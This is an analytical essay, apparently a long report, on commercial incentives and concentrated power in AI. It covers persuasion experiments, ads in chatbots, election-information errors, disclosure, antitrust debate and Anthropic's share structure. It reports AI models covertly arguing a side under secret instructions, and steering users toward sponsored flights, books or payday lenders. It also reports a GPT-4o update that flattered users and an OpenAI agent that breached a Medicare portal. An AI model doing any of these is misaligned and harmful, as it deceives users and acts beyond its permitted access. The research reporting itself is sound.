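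In experiments, chatbots that openly argue a case have large effects on people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's position on average across versions of the experiment. The researchers estimate that a model with every persuasive advantage they tested would move people by 15.9 points. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

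The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78%. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than half a point on average.

One of the findings suggests that the largest companies won't be the only ones with this ability. The researchers took a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. The leading companies' advantage is probably their audience, since hundreds of millions of people already consult their assistants.

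Newer models persuade at least as well as older ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and none refused the task in any conversation.

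Chatbots also shifted people's opinions of candidates in experiments during real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, summarised in Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). In the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025). But the participants had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot they knew would try to persuade them, which is not how most people use assistants.

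Velez and his co-authors tested what happens when people don't know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. They built their own chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

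Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 shifted by 21 percentage points after the open conversation but by only 1 point after the covert arguments, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. People who received more of the arguments were no more persuaded.

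This experiment is the best evidence so far on covert political steering, and it weakens the more alarming predictions. If a third of voters used an assistant that secretly favoured one side of a ballot measure, the experiment's central estimate implies that the result would shift by at most about a third of a point, which would matter only in a very close vote. But a determined company could train a model to persuade, whereas the researchers only instructed theirs to. The experiment also tested only arguments that the chatbot added to its answers, and a company could steer people by leaving things out, such as unflattering news about its owner.

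### When the business shapes the answers

Answers can also drift towards whatever a company measures or earns money from, without anyone deciding to mislead the public. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in a trial had liked the new version, and the company released it even though some of its expert testers felt it was slightly off.

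OpenAI had trained the model on users' approval and then treated approval as a reason to launch the change, though no advertiser had paid for the flattery. The company reversed the change quickly because the flattery was so obvious that users mocked it, but a milder version might have lasted much longer.

Advertising creates a more direct conflict. Altman had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a "last resort", but OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed AI companies' own documentation and found that by May, eligible users of ChatGPT's free version and low-priced Go plan could see ads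 below an answer. The review also found that the companies had mostly chosen clearly labelled ads. Google was also placing some ads within its AI-written search summaries in certain markets.

This arrangement protects users only if the ads stay out of the answer itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

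| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

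Switching from search to a neutral chatbot made little difference. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled, and labels did not reduce that share by a statistically significant amount. The chatbots seem to have worked mostly by making the unsponsored books less appealing. They attached warnings to those books or described them in a flat sentence or two, and doing so predicted success better than praise did. The basic-income experiment did not test this kind of steering by omission.

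The ads that OpenAI documented in May are closest to the chatbot with neutral descriptions, so the experiment is fairly reassuring about them. It is much less reassuring about letting advertisers influence the answer. The stakes were low, since participants were choosing a free book priced at $10 or less. People may be more careful when choosing a mortgage, though a company would also gain more by persuading them.

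A model may favour a sponsor without firm instructions to do so. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a system prompt that suggested, but did not require, favouring certain airlines, then asked them to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Among recent models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models were more likely to recommend the expensive flight to customers who seemed well off. A company could therefore get sponsored answers from most of these models with a sentence or two of instruction, which users would have no way to see.

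Companies do have some reason to hold back on advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of chatbot pricing, finds that a better assistant makes advertising more valuable but also increases what users lose when ads interfere with it. Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors. For adults, company policy currently determines most of the line between ads and answers.

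### Plain error

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how AI services answered voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers from seven services, covering 63 closely fought races. McQue reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that about 14% of the answers on voting logistics in October's data were wrong or out of date. Roughly 6% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline.

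Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the ordinary website.

For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) examined more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots and traced many of the errors to websites that also seemed to have been written with AI. This suggests that unreliable sources, rather than deliberate manipulation, caused many of the errors. Nobody has an obvious motive for giving voters the wrong registration deadline, and Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude performed worst, had publicised its efforts to supply Claude with reliable election information.

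So the voting test is poor evidence that companies manipulate the public. It does show one danger of concentration, because a mistake in a widely used assistant can reach voters across the country at once, while a misprint in a local newspaper misleads only its readers. But concentration also lets the company correct the mistake for everyone at once.

### What companies tell outsiders

Outsiders can test an assistant's answers, but they find it much harder to learn what went into the model or what went wrong inside the company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored leading developers out of 100 on how much they disclosed. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Companies revealed least about their training data, their compute and the effects of their models after release. The researchers had added companies and changed some of the questions, so part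 of the fall may reflect a harder test. But IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, which suggests that a company can disclose far more than most choose to. However, IBM was not competing to build the most capable model and probably had less to lose from disclosure.

A breach in Australia shows how a lack of disclosure can affect the public. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may have been slow to notice the breach or slow to report it, but in either case the government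 responsible for the data could not check the damage or warn anyone during those three months.

Companies reply that some secrecy protects the public, and a case from December 2026 supports them. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, and had told the US government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

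The companies had good reason to withhold the details, because publishing an attack method before anyone has a defence would put people at risk. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agrees that disclosure needs care. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy gives developers time to build defences, but they need to know what they are defending against.

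Companies keep much more secret than safety concerns can justify. Those concerns justify withholding a way to break encryption, but they don't explain why a government should wait three months to hear about a breach of its own system. Competition and fear of lawsuits are likelier reasons than safety for companies to disclose so little about their training data.

### Who controls the writing that models learn from

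AI companies train models on articles, books, research and records that other people produced. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that this practice could eventually discourage people from producing such material.

The argument starts from an old problem in economics. Information is expensive to create but costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Writers and researchers have earned a living partly because copyright limited copying, and partly because finding what was useful in a mass of material took skill and effort. AI weakens both protections. A model can absorb a newspaper investigation's facts and ideas, which copyright does not cover, and give them to readers who never visit the newspaper. The main ways left to profit from information are to keep it secret,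 to get government funding, or to be large enough to exploit it before anyone else can. Secrecy and size favour companies with a lot of capital, and everyone else has less reason to publish.

Vincent and his co-authors propose that journalists, researchers, artists and other producers form organisations to negotiate with AI companies. These organisations would bargain over payment, what the companies could use the material for, and what the companies had to report about its use.

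Newspapers could get more from AI companies by bargaining together. Suppose, for illustration, that the reporting of a hundred newspapers is worth $1 billion to an AI company. The papers cover many of the same events, so losing any one of them would cost the company only $1 million. A newspaper negotiating alone could not get more than that, so a hundred separate deals would bring in at most $100 million. If the newspapers negotiated as a group, they could threaten to withhold all of their reporting, which would cost the company $1 billion.

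Competition law is the biggest obstacle, because a hundred newspapers agreeing on a price may look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state that such groups are lawful, though they acknowledge in a footnote that producers could also form unhealthy cartels. The groups would also need to estimate reliably how much a given body of work improves a model, and to stop companies from obtaining that work without a deal. Stopping them may be the hardest part, since AI companies have already copied much of the public internet and can train new models partly on the output of old ones.

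The proposal is a position paper, and nobody has tried it at the intended scale. Vincent and colleagues' most dramatic warning, of a "capital singularity" in which wealth and information end up with very few actors or just one, is a long extrapolation. But they also raise a problem for people like LeCun and Konwinski, who see openness as the answer to concentration, because those with the most money and computing power can do the most with free information. Charging for information also favours rich companies, which can afford licences that start-ups cannot. Vincent and colleagues suggest that producers might let everyone except the market leaders use some material freely.

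### Switching, rival assistants and older media

People who distrust an assistant can switch to another. In the basic-income experiment, those whose chatbot had secretly argued with them rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) that a chatbot also loses some of its power to persuade when people think it has a political bias. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid obvious propaganda.

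But people have to notice that a chatbot is steering them before they can decide to stop using it for that reason. In the bookshop experiment, only 22% of people whose chatbot tried to persuade them, with no labels or warning, reported any bias. Organisations that have built their work around one provider also face the cost of switching, as Marciniak notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), though someone with a free account faces almost none.

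Users can sometimes protect themselves without switching. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, the sponsored flight was recommended 46.9% of the time. Asking first for a neutral comparison table cut this to 1.0%. But this only helps people who suspect they need it, and someone in financial trouble may not think to ask. When the researchers told two older OpenAI models to promote payday lenders, both did so to a financially distressed user in every one of 200 trials.

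Competition between assistants protects people best when the assistants have different faults. Grok's behaviour in May 2025 stood out partly because other chatbots did not share it, and a voter who compared two services before the midterms had a better chance of catching a wrong date. Competition offers less protection against a weakness the assistants share. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between their five models in how well they sold sponsored books. Marciniak adds that assistants that seem independent may rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier.

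Sceptics also point out that newspapers and broadcasters often had few owners, many of whom had strong political views. The researcher Morgan Wack says in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that search engines were not neutral either. The chatbots in that test debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and another expert said a teacher would be delighted with that result from students using a search engine. An assistant may well leave many people better informed than these older sources did.

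This history is only partly reassuring, because chatbots differ from newspapers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A newspaper also shows all its readers the same page, so rivals and critics can see what it prints, while a chatbot answers each person in private. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly ask an assistant the same questions and watch for changes in its answers. That would probably catch another incident like Grok's, but if an assistant draws on a user's past conversations, an auditor with a test account cannot see how it answers that user unless the company opens its records.

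## The case that these worries are overstated or premature

People who reject the warnings about profit and concentrated control argue that the worries are overstated, premature, or both, often without distinguishing the two claims. The first claim is that the harm is smaller than critics allege, or that companies mostly profit by serving their users. The second is that the market is too young to judge and that acting now would do more damage than waiting.

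Someone can believe these worries are premature without believing they are overstated, and vice versa. An economist might think that an AI monopoly would be terrible and still advise against intervening until one starts to form. Another might think that even an established monopoly would do little harm, because users would keep most of the benefit. Showing that the worries are overstated requires some measurement of harms and benefits, while showing that they are premature requires comparing acting now with acting later. The argument that they are premature no longer applies once the market has matured.

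In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that concentration in AI "does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He pointed to at least five frontier laboratories that keep overtaking one another. The phrase "right now" leaves it unclear whether he would object if the industry became concentrated later.

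### What users gain beyond what they pay

A company that cannot force anyone to buy from it has to offer something people value more than the price. If AI companies profit this way, commercial incentives push them towards what users want, and it is a mistake to treat profit as opposed to the public interest. Economists measure what users gain as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $10 a month.

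Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so prices reveal little about what the tools are worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gave a demand curve, and the area under the curve gave an average value of $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025. Nguyen's running update of the estimate, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users.

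Brynjolfsson's team compared the $172 billion with the leading companies' estimated worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025, and concluded that users capture most of the gains. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by two of the researchers, which put user benefit in 2024 at $97 billion and American revenue at about $7 billion. The pattern fits older technologies too. The economist William Nordhaus found that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major advances in the late twentieth century.

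Users valued AI very unevenly. Half would have given it up for about $11 a month, while 12% turned down even $500. The method caps valuations at $500, but that 12% still accounts for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. If everyone valued AI at the median, the total would be about $16 billion a year, not far above the revenue figure. The average is the right number for calculating a total, and the cap may make it too low. But the claim that users get most of the benefit depends largely on a minority who value AI highly.

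Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people may answer differently when the money is real. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out companies' profits and any effects on third parties, and they name "digital addiction" as one harm they did not count. A habit-forming assistant could score well on this measure, since people would want a lot of money to give it up. Investors in loss-making developers such as OpenAI also pay for part of the surplus, so users may gain less once shareholders want a return.

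The survey's most important limit for this dispute is that it asked about all AI tools at once, so it measured what the technology is worth to people rather than what any one company adds. Valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than others. The researchers suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. This supports the sceptics, because a company with close substitutes cannot charge much. But it also means that users might gain nearly as much from thirty small laboratories or a public one, so a large surplus does not justify concentrated control.

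A benefit of this size is strong evidence in the companies' favour on the total-welfare reading of the public interest, but it does little to resolve the question on the protective and democratic readings.

### Why acting too early can be the costlier mistake

The standard argument for waiting comes from competition law. Easterbrook (1984), in *Limits of Antitrust*, observed that judges often cannot tell a harmful business practice from a useful one. He wanted rules that minimise the combined cost of harmful practices that courts allow, useful practices that they condemn or deter, and running the system. Since some errors are unavoidable, he preferred errors of leniency. The high prices of a wrongly tolerated monopoly attract competitors who eventually erode its power, whereas a ruling that wrongly bans a useful practice becomes a precedent that competitors cannot undo.

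As an invented example, suppose an authority is deciding whether to block a partnership between a cloud company and an AI developer, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the partnership is harmful. A harmful partnership would cost the public $1 billion a year for three years, until rivals ended its market power. A harmless one would benefit the public by $500 million a year, and a mistaken ban would last ten years.

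- Holding back has an expected cost of 30% of $3 billion, or $0.9 billion.
- Blocking has an expected cost of 70% of $5 billion, or $3.5 billion.

The authority should hold back, even though a harmful partnership does twice as much damage in a year as a mistaken ban. Blocking is better only if the chance of harm is above 62.5%, the point at which either choice would do the same expected damage.

Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, applied this reasoning to the large digital companies and noted how deeply the US Supreme Court had built it into competition law. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) extended the reasoning to AI in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, which addressed the US Justice Department's inquiry into competition in AI. The center is a research organisation that is usually sceptical of intervention. According to MLex's *Antitrust overenforcement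 in AI markets against Big Tech*, they warned that too much enforcement could cause the harms that officials wanted to prevent.

In October 2025 ICLE (2025) made a broader case to the White House for what it calls strategic forbearance. Agencies would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gathered evidence, and would write rules for AI later. ICLE argues that waiting has an "option value" because a regulator can still act next year with better information. Its model is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, which barred most safety rules for the design of passenger spacecraft until 2023 unless a serious accident occurred. Regulators continued to license launches and investigate accidents, and a large industry developed.

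The spaceflight law shows that forbearance doesn't have to mean doing nothing. But passengers had to give informed consent to the risk, and the law continued to protect people on the ground. Many of the people AI might harm, such as patients in a hospital that criminals attack with AI, are in the same position as the people on the ground.

ICLE also wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train AI models. This is in tension with the case for waiting, because a national ban on state rules would itself be an early and sweeping decision, and it would end experiments that regulators could learn from. ICLE replies that conflicting state laws are expensive, especially for small firms. It cites an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost businesses over $1 trillion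 in a decade. That estimate is for privacy laws rather than AI laws, and a cost alone cannot show that the laws did more harm than good. Google has disclosed that it funds both ICLE and ITIF, which is a reason to check their numbers carefully, though Easterbrook's reasoning predates Google and does not depend on who repeats it.

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026) compares regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He argues that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers are mostly a sensible division of labour, in which the cloud companies supply money and computers and the developers supply expertise. Developers also usually deal with several cloud companies at once. He adds that leaders in digital markets often lose their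 lead quickly, as Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm did after the iPhone appeared.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a list of fallen leaders cannot show how often leaders fall unless it also includes those that stayed on top. Apple and Google, which displaced the old phone makers, have led the market ever since. Barnett also cites a survey in which the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% to 32% in about seven years. But the same survey found that Instagram use rose from 52% to 62%, and Facebook's parent company owns Instagram.

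Barnett thinks the likelier market failure is that AI companies use copyrighted work without paying for it, and he wants courts or legislatures to strengthen authors' rights. On that point he is closer to critics such as Vincent and his co-authors than to most defenders of the industry.

The most direct reply to Easterbrook's followers accepts their method but disputes their assumptions. In *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, Baker (2015) argues that they systematically exaggerate how often courts condemn useful conduct and how much harm this does, while underestimating the harm from leniency. In his view, expected-cost reasoning is neutral, and only these assumptions bias it against intervention. In the example above, the case for not intervening depends heavily on the assumption that rivals would break a harmful partnership's hold within three years.

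### When waiting removes the choice

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the opposite danger in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can steer it easily but do not know enough about its effects to decide where it should go. By the time the effects are clear, so many businesses, habits and investments depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem became known as the Collingridge dilemma.

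The dilemma does not refute the error-cost argument. Easterbrook and Collingridge agree that information improves with time, but Easterbrook assumed that markets correct themselves while legal mistakes persist, and Collingridge thought that the technology itself becomes hard to change. The table shows how much this difference matters in the partnership example. It keeps the 30% chance of harm and the same yearly costs, and varies only how long each mistake lasts.

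| Harmful partnership lasts | Mistaken ban lasts | Expected cost of holding back | Expected cost of blocking | Block if chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10 years | $0.9 billion | $3.5 billion | 62.5% |
| 3 years | 2 years | $0.9 billion | $0.7 billion | 25% |
| 20 years | 10 years | $6 billion | $3.5 billion | 20% |
| 20 years | 2 years | $6 billion | $0.7 billion | about 5% |

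If harmful market power corrects itself quickly and bans are hard to lift, a competition authority should wait until it is fairly sure of harm before acting. If market power lasts for decades and the authority can lift a mistaken ban after two years, even a small chance of harm justifies acting. The legal article *Synthetic futures and competition law* argues that competition law should adopt the precautionary principle for threats of this kind.

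The evidence on AI is mixed, because some advantages fade much faster than others. A lead in model quality lasts only months. A merger is much harder to undo once the two companies have combined their staff and computer systems, and years of commitments to build data centres are also much harder to cancel. Political influence may be the hardest to undo. Waiting has option value only if the government will still be able to act later, and companies that grow powerful enough to block new rules can prevent it from doing so.

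Policies differ in the same way. A government can quickly repeal a reporting requirement, but it can hardly reassemble a company it has broken up. The error-cost argument is therefore much stronger against break-ups than against disclosure. Barnett criticises the Justice Department for having sought to make Google notify it of every investment in an AI company. By the error-cost argument, this should be one of the easier interventions to accept. Notification might put off a few investors, but a mistake would be easy to correct, and the notices would supply the evidence that advocates of waiting say they want.

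Collingridge advised favoring decisions whose errors are easy to detect and correct. This advice rules out some hasty regulation, but it also counts against letting an industry settle into a form that nobody can later change.

### Slow change and the danger of restricting access

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known sceptical account of AI's power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of products and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but factories took nearly forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity because owners first had to redesign their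 buildings and reorganise the work. The essay also warns about the concentration of power.

If they are right, a company that builds a much better model does not suddenly gain control of the economy, and institutions have time to respond. That supports the claim that drastic measures are premature. Their early evidence was that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This argument is in tension with the surplus estimates. If users already gain $172 billion a year, the technology's effects are arriving quickly, and it is harder to argue that the market is too young to judge.

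Narayanan and Kapoor do not think worries about power are overstated. If AI is a normal technology, they expect inequality, concentration of power and the decline of the free press to matter more than catastrophes, because these harms come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests.

They therefore oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on open-weight models. Such policies leave fewer companies in the market. If thousands of products then rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. Like Konwinski, they want people outside a few companies to be able to do safety research on the most capable models.

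Their alternative is resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm from any source. Their follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), gives the examples of screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find security flaws in hospital and power grid systems. Nuclear controls worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, so restrictions would gain a few months at most and would have to become ever more intrusive. They concede that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and that the US government has been poor at this.

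Whether this advice is sound depends on how dangerous the most capable systems turn out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that making AI widely available would help if it is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend widening access cautiously and being ready to change course. However, releasing open-weight models, the measure that does most to spread control, may not be reversible, because a published model cannot be recalled.

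Their position has shifted somewhat as AI has improved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern. His main example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called AI transformative and said they expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think slow-moving institutions will limit its effects. That argument is less reassuring about AI development inside a laboratory, because a company that uses AI to develop better AI does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

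### How 272 experts rated the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of specialist opinion. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants considered each risk within their expertise and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

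Power centralisation scored 3.47 out of 5, fourth among 24 risks, and the highest score was 3.49. On average the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Of all the experts, 23.5% put it among their three greatest concerns, and only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often. One expert blamed "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone", which is close to Collingridge's worry.

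The experts also put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, where developers racing for advantage release unsafe systems, at about 17%, falling to 7% with precautions. So they seem to have thought racing would be easier to fix than concentrated power. The difference could be noise, because the uncertainty ranges are wide and different experts rated different risks.

These ratings show that worry about concentration is common among people who study AI risks, but there is little reason to trust the percentages as forecasts. Some participants volunteered, and people who worry about AI are more likely to do so. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such figures altogether because there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate them. Saeri and colleagues themselves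 report sharp disagreement about power centralisation for much the same reason.

The definitions are also too broad. The category combined concentrated power with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who worried only about inequality could have given it a high score. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths or a worldwide collapse of democracy, but also a financial loss of over $100 billion. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that American users gain more than that from AI every year, so on the financial measure alone, AI could cause a catastrophe and still leave people better off in total.

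## The case that a company can bind itself to a public purpose

Some people who run frontier companies accept much of what critics say about racing and concentrated power, but still build the technology. They assume that somebody will build it anyway, since several rich companies and more than one government want it, so a careful developer that stays out leaves the work to others. If it leads, it can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are practical and advise governments from experience. Leading is expensive, so the developer has to sell products and attract investors. That money could change its priorities, so it should legally bind itself to its public purpose while it still wants to.

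Anthropic has long defended its existence in roughly these terms. But every careful company is also another competitor. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to lead, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI with similar worries about it. Each time, the field gained another strong team, which gave the leaders a reason to hurry. Anyone who believes they are more careful than the current leaders can make the same argument, so it can justify starting new companies indefinitely.

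Defenders reply that one more company hardly changes the pace of a crowded race, because its money and engineers would otherwise go to rivals. Whether a careful company's entry makes the world safer depends on its chance of leading, how much safer its lead would be, and how much risk it adds by speeding up the race. As an invented example, suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if an ordinary developer leads and 10% if a careful one does, and the careful entrant has a 30% chance of leading. Its entry then lowers the risk by 30% of ten percentage points, or three points. If it also adds two points by speeding everyone up, the risk falls by one point overall. But if commercial pressure makes the entrant less careful, so that its lead is only four points safer than an ordinary developer's, the benefit shrinks to 1.2 points and its entry raises the overall risk by 0.8 points.

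So the argument holds only if the company stays careful after it has become rich, which the legal commitments are meant to ensure. Even then, one company's restraint may achieve little. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, expect companies without such commitments to rush into any profitable work that a committed company gives up.

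### What Delaware law requires

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have to put shareholders first, while directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh its public purpose and the people the company affects. A director meets this duty if the decision is informed, the director has no personal conflict of interest, and the decision is not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. So a board would probably meet it whether it gave up half the company's profit for safety or almost none.

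Only shareholders can sue over the balance. In a listed company, they must own, alone or together, 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so a fairly small fund could bring a case. Fried and Reiter expect that a shareholder who sued to defend the mission would face difficulties because the law gives directors so much discretion.

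The intended beneficiaries cannot sue directors for striking the wrong balance between profit and the public benefit. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. If criminals used an AI model to attack a hospital, an injured patient might still sue the developer under ordinary law, but could not sue over how its directors had struck that balance. The rule is practical, because Anthropic's stated beneficiary is humanity, and a company could hardly operate if any of eight billion people could challenge its decisions in court. But it leaves enforcement to shareholders, who would lose money if the company gave up profit for the public benefit.

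The law also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose, but does not require an outside audit. The company can drop its public benefit status if the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes agree, unless its charter sets a stricter rule. The legal form therefore protects directors who want to put safety first, but does little to make other directors do so. Anthropic added further controls for this reason.

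### Anthropic's five classes of shares

A company's shares usually carry both a claim on profits and a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its preliminary prospectus, describes a structure that separates the two and also splits the votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, currently four of seven seats | None |
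| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Full |

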